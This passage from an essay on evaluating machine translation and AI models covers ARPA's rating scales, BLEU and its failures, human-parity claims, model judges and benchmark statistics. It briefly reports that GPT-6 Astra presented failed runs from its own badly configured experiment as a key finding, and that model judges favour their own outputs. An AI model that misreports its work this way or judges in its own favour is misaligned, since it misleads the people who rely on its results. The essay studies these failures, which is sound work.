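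The other 1992 measure used a panel of three professional translators for each language. They marked errors of grammar, vocabulary, style and spelling, using a method adapted from the US government's system for grading human translators. The method was attractive because it had not been designed with machines in mind, so it should not have favoured any of them. White, O'Connell and O'Mara report in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* that it was very hard to find enough experts who could spare a week or more, and even harder to get them to agree. The systems also made so many errors that the evaluators had to change the grading limits, which could have introduced the bias they were trying to avoid.

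The adequacy and fluency ratings that replaced the panel did not require experts. Someone who knew only English could rate a passage's adequacy in 11 minutes and its fluency in four, whereas a panellist had spent 26 minutes on a passage. *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program*, by White and O'Connell, describes how the ratings worked.

To measure adequacy, evaluators divided a professional translation of the passage into fragments of 5 to 20 words. A rater scored how much of each fragment's meaning was present in the machine's version, from 1 (absent or almost incomprehensible) to 5 (completely present). To measure fluency, a rater saw only the machine's version and scored how well each sentence read as English, also from 1 to 5. The third measure was the comprehension test, which had six questions on each passage. ARPA renamed it "informativeness" in August 1994. The name is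 confusing because a high score on ARPA's test was good for the translation, whereas in Carroll's experiment it was bad.

In January 1994 the evaluators put all three measures on a scale from 0 to 1. If *r* is a rating from 1 to 5 and Σ means the sum over the passage, then

fluency = Σ(*r* − 1) / (4 × number of sentences)

adequacy = Σ(*r* − 1) / (4 × number of fragments)

informativeness = correct answers / 6

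A passage of five sentences with fluency ratings of 4, 3, 2, 5 and 3 therefore scores 12/20, or 0.6. The year before, evaluators divided each rating by 5, so even a passage with the lowest possible ratings scored 0.2. Comparing the published figures for the two years directly is therefore misleading. Candide's fluency appears to fall from 0.580 in 1993 to 0.524 in January 1994, but the 1993 score would have been 0.475 under the 1994 formula. Candide had improved on the same scale, although the texts had also changed.

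White and colleagues preferred the new measures partly because they were more sensitive, meaning that the differences between systems were large compared with the variation in each system's own scores. Sensitivity is useful for comparing systems, but a sensitive test can still lack construct validity. In January 1994 the most sensitive of the three measures was fluency, which raters judged without seeing the source text or a correct translation. The comprehension test, which came closest to what a reader might do with the text, was by far the least sensitive.

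### Commercial systems ahead of funded research

In the January 1994 round, thirty people, from high-school students to people in their sixties, made an average of 769 judgements each in one day, or well under a minute per judgement. ARPA's evaluators tested the three research systems and 13 production systems, which were already in regular use. The table compares the research system for each language with the best production system on each measure.

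| Source language and measure | Research system | Best production system |
|---|---|---|
| French, fluency | Candide 0.524 | XLT 0.554 |
| French, adequacy | Candide 0.638 | XLT 0.786 |
| French, comprehension | Candide 0.781 | XLT 0.851 |
| Spanish, fluency | Pangloss 0.176 | SPANAM 0.520 |
| Spanish, adequacy | Pangloss 0.377 | SPANAM 0.719 |
| Spanish, comprehension | Pangloss 0.570 | SPANAM 0.798 |
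| Japanese, fluency | Lingstat 0.114 | NEC's Pivot 0.211 |
| Japanese, adequacy | Lingstat 0.147 | Pivot and Systran 0.223 |
| Japanese, comprehension | Lingstat 0.509 | Below 0.509 |

SPANAM, which the Pan American Health Organization used every day, was far ahead of Pangloss, the weakest Spanish system on every measure. Candide was much closer to its rival, trailing in fluency by no more than the results' pooled standard deviation of 0.03. The Japanese scores are odd because Lingstat was last for fluency and adequacy but first for comprehension, so a sponsor's opinion of it would have depended on which measure he looked at. All the Japanese fluency and adequacy scores are so low that there may have been little difference between the systems left to measure.

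Years of dictionary work probably explain much of the production systems' lead. A buyer in 1994 would have been right to choose SPANAM over Pangloss. The same table was a poor guide for research sponsors, because statistical translation, the approach behind Candide, later displaced the rule-based systems that were outscoring it. The year-to-year change in Candide's score was better evidence of its promise than its rank.

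The evaluators also found that scores depended noticeably on the rater, the text, whether it was financial or general news, and its position in the booklet. Each rater had judged the same passages on all three measures, so a good impression from one could carry over to the next. For the August round, the evaluators gave raters different passages for each measure and raised the number of source texts from 20 to 100 per language. They also dropped translations that people had helped to produce, to test the translation engine alone.

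### Human parity in 2018

Neural translation changed the kind of error judges had to find. The systems now usually wrote good English, even when they got the meaning wrong, so a clear sentence was no longer much evidence of an accurate translation.

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its system had matched human translators on Chinese-to-English news. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan et al., 2018) defined parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations. Bilingual crowd workers (people hired online for small tasks) scored the translations from 0 to 100, comparing one sentence at a time with the Chinese original. Under this definition, anything that makes the ratings less sensitive to differences in quality, such as hurried raters or missing context, makes parity easier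 to reach.

Two groups soon repeated the comparison using Microsoft's published translations. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to choose between the human and machine versions. They preferred the machine's version for adequacy 50% of the time and the human's 41% when they saw isolated sentences, a difference that could easily be chance. When they compared whole articles, they preferred the human's version 52% of the time and the machine's 37%. A machine that translated each sentence separately might write the same name in two ways, and a judge who saw one sentence at a time could not notice the inconsistency. The professionals preferred the human translations for fluency in both conditions.

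Toral and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found another fault, this time in the test set, where half of the Chinese sentences came from English articles that translators had put into Chinese for the competition. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, so the machine was translating easier material than real Chinese news. The human translations were significantly better than the machine's on the sentences first written in Chinese, but the difference was not significant on the others. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between the human and machine translations than non-professionals did, and agreed with each other more.

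Carroll had expected the effects of missing context to balance out. By 2018 they mostly favoured the machine, because many of its remaining errors were visible only in context. Microsoft's system was still good enough that a protocol which had worked for decades could no longer distinguish its translations from a professional's.

### The return of the experts

Freitag and colleagues (2021) tested the ratings themselves in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, using output from leading systems in the 2020 WMT competition and several human translations, in English–German and Chinese–English. Professional translators read the sentences in context, marked each error, and classified it by type and severity. Major errors usually carried a penalty of 5 points, minor errors 1 point, and minor punctuation errors 0.1 points. The penalty for a sentence that was not really a translation was 25 points.

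The professionals rated the human translations clearly higher than the machine translations. The competition's ratings, many of them by crowd workers, showed that gap less clearly and ranked the systems in a rather different order. Some automatic scores agreed with the professionals better than the crowd workers did.

This method is close to the one ARPA abandoned after 1992, and it is still expensive. But ARPA's panel was counting errors in output full of them, whereas a good neural translation may contain one or two in a paragraph. Having fewer errors made it more practical to mark every one, but it also made an overall impression less informative. Another expert can also check whether a marked word is wrong, which isn't possible with a single score such as 82.

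WMT has since moved the same way. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi et al., 2025) reports that the organisers of the 2025 campaign looked for difficult source texts and supplied them as whole documents. Professional annotators marked the errors in the output for about half of the 30 language pairs, and in most cases also gave an overall score. General language models did very well, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for most of the pairs.

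### Preference votes and model judges

People who evaluate frontier models have tried cheap judgements too. In 2023 researchers opened Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into ratings much like those of chess players. If one model's rating is *D* points higher than another's, the expected share of votes it wins against the other is

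1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of votes, and a 20-point lead to about 53%. Distinguishing a 20-point lead from a tie takes more than a thousand votes, but the site had plenty of visitors.

The votes have an advantage over Carroll's scales because people ask about things they want to know. But like ARPA's fluency raters, they often can't tell whether the answer is right. In 2024 the site's operators adjusted the ratings for the length and formatting of answers, and several models changed rank, so some of the apparent differences in quality had been differences in presentation. Developers can also tune their models to win votes, which makes a high rating even harder to interpret.

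A cheaper alternative is to have one model judge the answers of others. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) compared the verdicts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, with those of people. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with human judges 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. GPT-4 was therefore a fair substitute for those judges, but this agreement doesn't show that its verdicts were correct, just as agreement among crowd workers didn't show that the 2018 ratings were correct. GPT-4 also often changed its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers.

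Running every comparison in both orders is a simple remedy for that fault. Favouritism is harder to remove. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models scored their own summaries above others that human readers considered equally good. The better a model was at recognising its own writing, the stronger its preference tended to be. These were small effects on short texts by older models, so it matters whether current models do the same with serious work.

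### Epoch's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has tested this on its own staff's tasks. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders judged the results against a rubric listing what they would expect from an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

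They warn against taking this to mean that the models are 65% of the way to automation. The models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra designed and ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set the limit on response length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader who read only the write-up might well have given it a high mark. Someone had to know how such an experiment can go wrong to catch the error, just as Läubli's translators had to see the rest of the article.

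Newer models did somewhat better in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

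The two leading models were roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, had reported a record score of 174 on the index for Fable 5.2. In October the mismatch was reversed, with GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index but only equal to it on Epoch's tasks. The index was therefore a poor guide to which leading model would do this work better. The number of tasks is small, however. If all 11 tasks in the October set counted equally, scoring 0% instead of 65% on one of them would lower a model's average by about six points.

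The finding that no model passed any task should also be interpreted with care. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a task that involved making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks makes sense if the aim is to find out what the models still can't do, but a set that drops tasks as models master them will always make the models look unready. An estimate of how much of Epoch's work AI can do should include the chart task.

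Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. Having people grade short answers costs little, so the strongest reason to use a model as a judge is to avoid paying experts to read long and complicated work, which is where Epoch found the bias. A developer could reduce the risk by using a rival's model as the judge, but that would not help if different models favor the same sort of writing.

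### Which humans to compare with

Scores like these mean more when people have done the same work under the same conditions. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with one by a paid professional, and an agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index first appeared. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. These newer models also had better software around them, so the increase is not entirely due to the models.

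This score is much stricter than Epoch's because a project that is nearly good enough gets no credit. Under the same rule, every model in Epoch's November round would have scored zero, including the one that met over 80% of the requirements.

Human level on the index is probably well below 100%. If two professionals are equally skilled and the evaluators rarely call a tie, the second will match or beat the first on only about half of the projects. An agent at 50% might therefore already be as good as the people it is competing with. The only way to know is to have more than one professional do each project, which is expensive. Carroll rated three human translations on the same scale as the mach
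translations, and found that quick human translations averaged from 7.36 to 8.21 and that even the published one scored below 9.

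## Automatic scores: what BLEU measured and where it misled

Carroll and ARPA both needed people to read every translation they scored. A sponsor could afford that once or twice a year, but not after every change to a system. Speech recognition researchers had a quicker method, using a program to compare the output with a transcript and count the wrong words. That doesn't work for translation, because a sentence has many correct translations, with different words in different orders.

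In July 2001, IBM researchers showed DARPA's TIDES programme a way round this problem, a method called BLEU ("bilingual evaluation understudy"). *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics* (Doddington, 2002) describes how NIST tested the method and made it the basis of the programme's main measure. BLEU counts the short word sequences that a machine's output shares with one or more human translations of the same text, called references. People still have to write the references, but a computer can then score any number of new outputs at almost no cost.

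### How BLEU works

A run of *n* consecutive words is called an *n*-gram. For each length from one word to four, the program calculates a precision:

*p*ₙ = matching *n*-grams in the output / all *n*-grams in the output

BLEU limits the credit for an *n*-gram to the highest number of times it appears in any one reference, a rule known as clipping. Without clipping, the output "the the the the" would have perfect one-word precision against any reference containing "the". If the reference contains "the" twice, clipping reduces the precision to 2/4.

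The program then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is the fourth root of their product, and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, *BP*:

BLEU = *BP* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

*BP* is 1 if the output's length *c* exceeds the reference length *r*, and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) otherwise.

Four-word matches are much rarer than one-word matches, so single words would dominate an ordinary average. BLEU uses a geometric mean, so halving any of the four precisions lowers the score by the same proportion. Without the brevity penalty, a program could get a high precision by translating only the phrases it was most likely to get right. Scores run from 0 to 1, but researchers often multiply them by 100, so one "BLEU point" is 0.01 on the original scale.

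Suppose the only reference is "the minister denied that he had met the ambassador in Paris last week", which has 13 words. The table gives the scores of four possible outputs.

| Output | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the minister **disputed** that he had met the ambassador in Paris last week | 12/13 | 10/12 | 8/11 | 7/10 | 0.79 |
| the minister **confirmed** that he had met the ambassador in Paris last week | 12/13 | 10/12 | 8/11 | 7/10 | 0.79 |
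| the minister said he had not met the ambassador in Paris last week | 11/13 | 8/12 | 5/11 | 4/10 | 0.57 |
| the minister denied that he had met the ambassador | 9/9 | 8/8 | 7/7 | 6/6 | 0.64 |

The second output reverses the meaning but scores the same as the first, because neither "disputed" nor "confirmed" is in the reference and BLEU treats all unmatched words alike. The third is correct but scores much lower because of its phrasing. Everything in the fourth matches the reference, but it has only nine words to the reference's 13, so its brevity penalty is e^(1 − 13/9), or 0.64.

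BLEU is least reliable on single sentences. The program normally adds up matches over a whole test set before calculating the precisions, so bad luck with phrasing largely averages out. Reversals of meaning also average out if every system makes them about equally often. But if one system writes "confirmed" for "denied" more often than its rivals, its BLEU score will not reflect these extra errors.

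### NIST's test of the score

DARPA commissioned NIST to build a scoring program from IBM's method. NIST let anyone download it and set up a service for teams that wanted a formal test. A team received a set of documents to translate but never saw the reference translations. It emailed its output to NIST, and a program emailed back the scores.

Doddington checked whether the scores agreed with human judgement, using ratings from ARPA's 1994 tests of French, Spanish and Japanese systems and from a 2001 trial in Chinese. He averaged the ratings for each system and correlated the averages with the systems' BLEU scores. Among machine translation systems, the correlations were above 90% in every comparison except the fluency of the Japanese systems. He attributed that exception to the Japanese systems being so similar in quality.

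This was good evidence, but there was less of it than the percentages suggest. Fifteen systems took part in the Chinese trial, but judges assessed only the six commercial ones and none of the nine research systems, even though the score's purpose in TIDES was to guide research. With only six systems, a measured correlation of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.33 to 0.99.

BLEU clearly scored professional translators above machines, but when Doddington compared the professionals with each other, the scores agreed with the judges far less than they had for the machines. He suggested that the differences between professionals were subtler. But he also reported that the human translations varied in quality about as much as the machine translations did, so the judges were seeing differences that BLEU mostly missed. This hardly mattered in 2002, because no machine translated as well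 as a professional.

Another of his findings favours automatic scoring. The Chinese texts came from three news sources, and the judges' ratings of the systems on one source agreed only loosely with their ratings on another. When both used the same source, the automatic scores agreed with the judges' ratings much more closely than those ratings agreed across sources. So changing the news source could have altered the ranking more than replacing the judges with a program.

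NIST also designed its own version of the score. It used an ordinary average in place of the geometric mean, which could vary a lot when there were few long matches. It counted sequences of up to five words, and gave more weight to rare ones. The weight of a sequence is

log₂ (occurrences of its first *n* − 1 words / occurrences of the whole sequence)

with both counts taken from the reference translations. For a single word, the top number is simply the total number of words. In 10,000 words of references, a word that occurs 500 times has a weight of 4.3 and a word that occurs once has a weight of 13.3. Missing a rare name therefore costs about three times as much as missing a common word like "of", whereas BLEU treats the two alike. The weights also made the score harder to inflate with common phrases. NIST softened the brevity penalty for small differences too, so that an output 5% too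 short loses about 1% of its score, compared with 5% under BLEU.

The NIST score agreed with adequacy ratings better than BLEU did in all four languages, but it agreed with fluency ratings better than BLEU only in Chinese. NIST planned to use this score to support research, but the official results it published in 2005 and 2006 were BLEU scores.

### Where BLEU and the judges disagreed

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, argued that a higher BLEU score was neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. They first showed how much BLEU lets word order vary. In their example, an Arabic–English system wrote "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane", followed by a garbled clause about Miami. Counting punctuation marks as words, 15 of the output's 18 words appeared in at least one of four reference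 translations, as did 10 of its 17 two-word sequences, 5 of its 16 three-word sequences and 3 of its 15 four-word sequences, which gives a BLEU score of about 0.42.

Cutting the sentence wherever two adjacent words do not form a matching pair leaves eight pieces. Shuffling these pieces destroys no matches, so all 40,320 (8!) orders score at least as well as the original. One of them begins "which will he was, when taken Appeared calm". Some other sentences had more than 10⁷³ such orders. Real systems do not shuffle their output at random, so this proves only that BLEU could miss serious errors. Translations closer to the references also have fewer such orders.

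The practical evidence came from NIST's 2005 evaluation. Linear B, a British company, entered a system in which people who knew no Arabic chose among English phrases the system offered, corrected the result, and checked the spelling of names with search engines. Judges rated its translations the best of those they assessed. But its BLEU score was 0.430, lower than those of five automatic systems, led by Google's at 0.513 (NIST, 2005).

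One sentence shows how this happened. In the reference, Iran's foreign minister, Kharazi, "would boycott" a conference because Jordan's king had accused Iran of "meddling" in Iraq. Linear B's version used "will not attend" and "interfering" instead. These are good translations, but they earned no credit under BLEU because none of the references used those words. The version from the system with the second-highest BLEU score omitted the boycott. That version had slightly more matching words and word pairs, while Linear B's had slightly more four-word matches. The two judges gave Linear B's version 5 and 4 for adequacy, and the other 3 and 2.

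Callison-Burch and colleagues had human ratings for seven entries. Differences in BLEU accounted for 14% of the variation in adequacy across all seven, but 87% when Linear B was excluded. The other six were all statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same data, and most of their developers had tuned them to BLEU. BLEU was a good guide to differences among these similar systems but failed on the one entry that people had helped to produce. NIST warned that Linear B's score was not directly comparable with the others because its helpers could use information from after the cut-off date for training data. That is a fair objection to ranking Linear B against the other entries, but it does not explain why BLEU scored the better translations lower.

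They found the same problem with the rule-based Systran. They trained a statistical system on only 1/64 of their French–English data, so that its BLEU score was just above Systran's, and had three judges rate 300 sentences from each. Systran's ratings were far higher than its BLEU score implied. The test sentences came from the European Parliament's proceedings, like the statistical system's training data, so that system had probably learned phrases common in the references. In NIST's 2005 Arabic test, Systran scored 0.108, about a fifth of Google's score. Given the French result, this does not show that its output was only a fifth as good.

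Joseph Olive, a manager at DARPA, made similar criticisms in a 2006 presentation, *Language Research at DARPA*. He called BLEU a "great tool for research" when scores were between 20 and 50, but said it was insensitive to whether a translation was comprehensible or accurate, and biased towards statistical systems. He showed two translations and asked which came from a system that had scored 0.51 and which from one that had scored 0.34. The first left out a verb, so it read that the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency "today, Monday, that" inspectors needed a few months. The second was awkward but complete. The scores match those of Google (0.51) and Sakhr, an Egyptian company (0.34), in the 2005 results.

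Olive chose the two sentences himself, so they prove little about the average quality of either system. But his case for a new measure did not depend on them. DARPA was about to fund systems that combined rules with statistics, and a score biased towards statistical systems would have been a poor way to judge them. Olive proposed counting the corrections a human editor had to make, a measure that became HTER.

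### How large a difference has to be

By 2019, systems were neural and most automatic scores correlated very highly with human ratings. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that a few very bad systems could produce much of this correlation. Suppose judges rate four systems at 70, 71, 72 and 73, and their BLEU scores are 31, 29, 29 and 31. The correlation is zero. Adding a terrible system with a rating of 40 and a BLEU score of 10 raises the correlation to 0.99, although BLEU scores still don't help in choosing among the four good systems.

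The real data from the 2019 WMT campaign contained several such cases. For English–German, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.97 across 22 systems, but it fell to 0.81 after Mathur and colleagues removed two outliers. The correlation for YiSi-2, a metric that compares the output with the source text and needs no reference, fell from 0.92 to −0.01.

The organisers of the 2019 campaign had noticed that metrics' correlations with human judgments often fell sharply among the best few systems, and suspected that the metrics failed on high-quality translation. Mathur and colleagues found similar instability in any small group of systems of similar quality, including weak ones, and concluded that there was too little data to tell whether metrics get worse as systems improve. The claim that BLEU stopped working because translation got too good is therefore unproven. There is stronger evidence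 that BLEU cannot reliably separate systems of similar quality, which is what researchers mostly use it for.

They also checked how often human judges confirmed BLEU gains of different sizes, using every pair of systems in the campaign. For gains of one or two points, which published papers typically claimed, judges confirmed a real improvement only about half of the time. For gaps of three to five points, the judges found no significant difference in about a quarter of cases. Newer metrics made fewer mistakes, but more than half of any one metric's mistakes were common to all five they tested, so agreement between metrics is weaker confirmation than it looks. Some of the mistakes may be the judges', because the ratings came from the same campaign whose 2020 judges Freitag's professional translators later contradicted.

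For *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) read 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared translation systems, and found BLEU scores in 98.8% of them. BLEU was the only evaluation, automatic or human, in 74.3% of the papers, and in 82.1% of those from the last two years of that period. Researchers had meanwhile proposed at least 108 new metrics, but 89% of these appeared in none of the papers except the ones introducing them. Significance tests were most common in 2011, appearing in 65% of papers, and became much rarer after 2016.

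Nearly 40% of the papers from 2019 and 2020 also compared their results with scores copied from earlier papers. Such comparisons are risky because a BLEU score depends on how the scoring program splits the text into words and whether it ignores capitalization. Marie and colleagues scored the same Chinese–English output in several common ways and got results from 36.6 to 39.5. That 2.9-point difference is larger than most of the improvements researchers were publishing. SacreBLEU, a program that standardizes the scoring, had been available since 2018, but many researchers did not use it.

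They also showed that a large difference in BLEU is not always statistically significant. In a Japanese–English test, they replaced one sentence of a system's output with a single word repeated 10,000 times, and BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7. The usual significance test repeatedly draws random samples of sentences and checks how often the same system scores higher. It correctly found no significant difference, because the whole drop came from one sentence.

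NIST had been more careful than most of the researchers who used its program. In its 2006 evaluation, it ran a significance test on all the systems, removed the lowest scorer and repeated the test until no significant difference remained (NIST, 2006). It published the remaining systems as one group, then repeated the procedure on those it had removed. Failing to find a difference does not show that systems are equal, but the groups at least discouraged readers from making much of differences in the third decimal place. NIST also reported separate scores for texts with four reference translations and texts with one. Google's main Arabic system scored 0.428 on the first set and 0.183 on the second. The texts differed as well, but a gap that large shows that a BLEU score means little unless readers know the test set and references.

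In 2006, NIST also used three other automatic metrics and human assessment, but its public report gave only BLEU scores. NIST's caveats about BLEU appeared in that report, above pages of rankings based on it.

### What the score was good for

All these critics still found uses for automatic scores. Callison-Burch and colleagues recommended BLEU for tracking broad changes to a single system, comparing systems of the same type, and setting a system's internal weights until someone proposed a better metric. Tracking changes was very useful on its own because BLEU could score translations faster than any panel of judges. A team could try a change, score thousands of sentences overnight, and drop the idea the next morning if the score fell.

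Even the finding that small gains were real only half of the time is less damaging in this setting. A team can use BLEU to reduce a hundred ideas to ten and then pay people to judge the ten. If five are real improvements, the team has still saved the cost of judging the other ninety. Some of the ninety may have been good ideas, especially ones that improved the translation without bringing its wording closer to the references. Callison-Burch and colleagues suggested going back to earlier work on grammar and word meanings that had failed to raise BLEU, because people might have noticed improvements that BLEU did not reflect.

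The errors that Mathur and colleagues found became rarer as the gap in BLEU grew, and in the early 2000s many gaps were large. In 2005, the Arabic systems trained on the standard data scored from 0.004 to 0.513. A sponsor could safely conclude that the top systems were much better than the bottom ones, at least if they were of the same type. The score was less reliable when researchers used it in papers to claim a gain of one point, with no human check.

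### The metrics that replaced it

Researchers have replaced BLEU with several kinds of metric. chrF counts matching sequences of characters, so "interfere" gets partial credit against "interfering". COMET-22, a neural network trained on past human ratings, predicts the rating a person would give. The newest approach is to ask a general language model to score the translation, usually without a reference translation.

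WMT tests these metrics every year by comparing them with human judgement. In 2026, annotators saw three systems' translations of each passage side by side and scored each translation from 0 to 100 (WMT, 2026). The table gives some of the organisers' results for eight priority language directions, as reproduced in *Hy-MT3* (2026), a technical report by Tencent's Hunyuan team. The passage score is a correlation that measures how well a metric predicts the differences between translations of the same passage. The system score measures how well a metric agrees with people on which of two systems is better, and a metric that couldn't tell any systems apart would get at least 0.5.

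| Metric | Type | Passage score | System score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | General language model | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General language model | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | Network trained on human ratings | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | Character matching | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU | BLEU calculated on pieces of words | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| BERTScore | Comparison of words by meaning | 0.496 | 0.858 |

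The language models clearly did best on single passages. This is a change from 2025, when *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) reported that reference-based metrics beat them there. Their lead is much smaller for ranking whole systems, and spBLEU, a close relative of the 2001 BLEU score, did better than COMET-22. Very bad systems may have helped the simple metrics again, since any pair that includes such a system is easy to rank. The references could also have affected the result in either direction. Some were machine translations that people had corrected, and for some language pairs a program had selected the references.

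In Tencent's own metric, TransRubric, a language model lists a translation's errors before scoring it. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, it did about as well as Gemini alone. Tencent also compared it with ten annotators on 651 translations between Chinese and English. The annotators' scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points, while ten runs of TransRubric differed by 3.3. Tencent calls its metric far more consistent than human judgement, but the comparison is between ten different people and one program run ten times.

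The better evidence is how often each rater preferred the same translation as a panel of experts. TransRubric matched the experts' choice on 59.9% of pairs, compared with 54.7% for the annotators on average and 61.3% for the best annotator, so it did better than most of the annotators. All the percentages are low, probably because many of the translations were about equally good.

For its main results, Tencent used two other models as TransRubric's judges, one of them DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. With these judges, DeepSeek's model ranked first among all the systems tested when it reasoned at length before translating. When an OpenAI model judged the same translations using a different scoring method, they ranked fourth, behind those of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3.1 Pro. This looks like the favouritism that Panickssery and colleagues found, but DeepSeek's model got no such advantage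 when it translated without the extra reasoning.

WMT's organisers still leave the final ranking to human evaluators. When they published automatic rankings in August 2025, in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, they said that human evaluation would replace them and warned that the scores might favour systems that use similar metrics to choose among their own candidate translations.

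### Benchmarks for frontier models

Developers of frontier models usually publish benchmark results as a table of percentages, often without error bars. GPQA Diamond, a popular benchmark, has 198 difficult science questions. If a model answers 90% of them correctly, the standard error is about 2.1 points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 86% to 94%. Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise, because both tend to fail on the hardest ones. But suppose one model gets ten questions right that the other misses, and misses six that the other gets right. The first model leads by two points, but 16 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 45% of the time.

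NIST's 2026 guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider range of questions the benchmark is supposed to represent. Evaluators often confuse the two. If a model gives the same 178 correct answers on every run, its accuracy on GPQA Diamond is known to be 90%, but its accuracy on similar questions is still uncertain by about four points either way. Running the model ten times on the same questions would not reduce that uncertainty, just as Carroll's extra raters could not make up for having too few sentences. NIST also describes statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each AI system, which can give more precise results if their assumptions hold.

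These practices are not yet common. For *Measuring What Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. Most of the later papers in Marie's survey also had no significance test, though that survey covered papers comparing systems rather than papers introducing benchmarks.

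Bean and colleagues were mainly concerned with construct validity. Many of the benchmarks were supposed to measure things like reasoning or safety, which have no agreed definition, and their developers often did little to show that the chosen tasks represented them. BLEU was better founded in this respect than many of its successors, because NIST checked it against human ratings before relying on it, and other researchers could later repeat the check and find the exceptions. A reasoning benchmark is much harder to check this way because there is no accepted measure of reasoning to compare it with. The nearest equivalent is to test whether the scores predict success at real work, as Epoch did with its own staff's tasks.

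*Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer et al., 2025) argues that researchers who test how well language models write in many languages are running into problems that translation researchers have already faced, and that they should borrow the solutions. These include significance tests, care with prompts that have themselves been translated, and regular checks of automatic judges against human judgments. The last recommendation is especially sound because many developers now rely on model judges, and few fields outside translation have an annual competition to test such judges.

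The comparison works less well for benchmarks with answers that a program can check exactly. A correct numerical answer to a mathematics problem cannot lose marks for its phrasing in the way Linear B's translations did. However, errors in the answer key can distort scores near the top of the scale. If the key were wrong on ten of 198 questions, a perfect expert would score 95%, and a model that scored 97% would have to be reproducing some of the errors. A few such errors hardly matter when models score 40%, so a benchmark can work well when it first appears and later become useless for ranking the best models.

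For a safety evaluation, the uncertainty can matter more than the score. Suppose a developer tries 100 dangerous requests and the model refuses all of them. The observed failure rate is zero, but the upper end of the 95% interval is about 3%, which is far too high for a model that will receive such requests thousands of times a day. Even that limit holds only if the 100 requests are a fair sample of what people will try. If they are all phrased the same way, the result is very weak evidence of how the model will respond to a user who phrases one differently.

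## Training to the score and leaking the test

Carroll warned that developers could build a mechanical measure, such as "some form of word-counting", into their systems and so make evaluation circular. Thirty-five years later, IBM introduced BLEU, which counts words, and by 2003 researchers were using it to build their systems.

Leakage is a different problem from training to the score and needs a separate fix. A system whose training data included the test can impress even a careful human judge but will do worse on new text, so a better measure doesn't solve the problem. Hiding the test helps prevent leakage, but a system tuned to BLEU can still get a flattering score on text that nobody on the team has seen.

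### Tuning to BLEU

A statistical translation system combined the scores of several models, such as one for phrase translations and one for natural English. The system's total for a candidate translation *e* was

score(*e*) = *w*₁*h*₁(*e*) + *w*₂*h*₂(*e*) + … + *w*ₖ*h*ₖ(*e*)

where each *h* is one model's score and each *w* is the weight of that model. The system output the candidate with the highest total. *Parameter Tuning*, a survey page, lists 47 publications that are mainly about setting the weights. Och (2003), in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, proposed what became the popular method, which is to choose the weights that give the best result on an automatic measure such as BLEU.

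The method needs a development set, a collection of sentences with reference translations that is separate from the test.

1. The system translates the development set with its current weights and keeps a list of, say, the 100 best candidates for each sentence.
2. The program varies one weight, *w*, and holds the others fixed. Each candidate's total is then a straight line, *a* + *bw*, so the winning candidate changes only where two lines cross.
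3. The program collects the crossing points from all the sentences, calculates BLEU for the whole development set in each interval between them, and moves *w* into the best interval.
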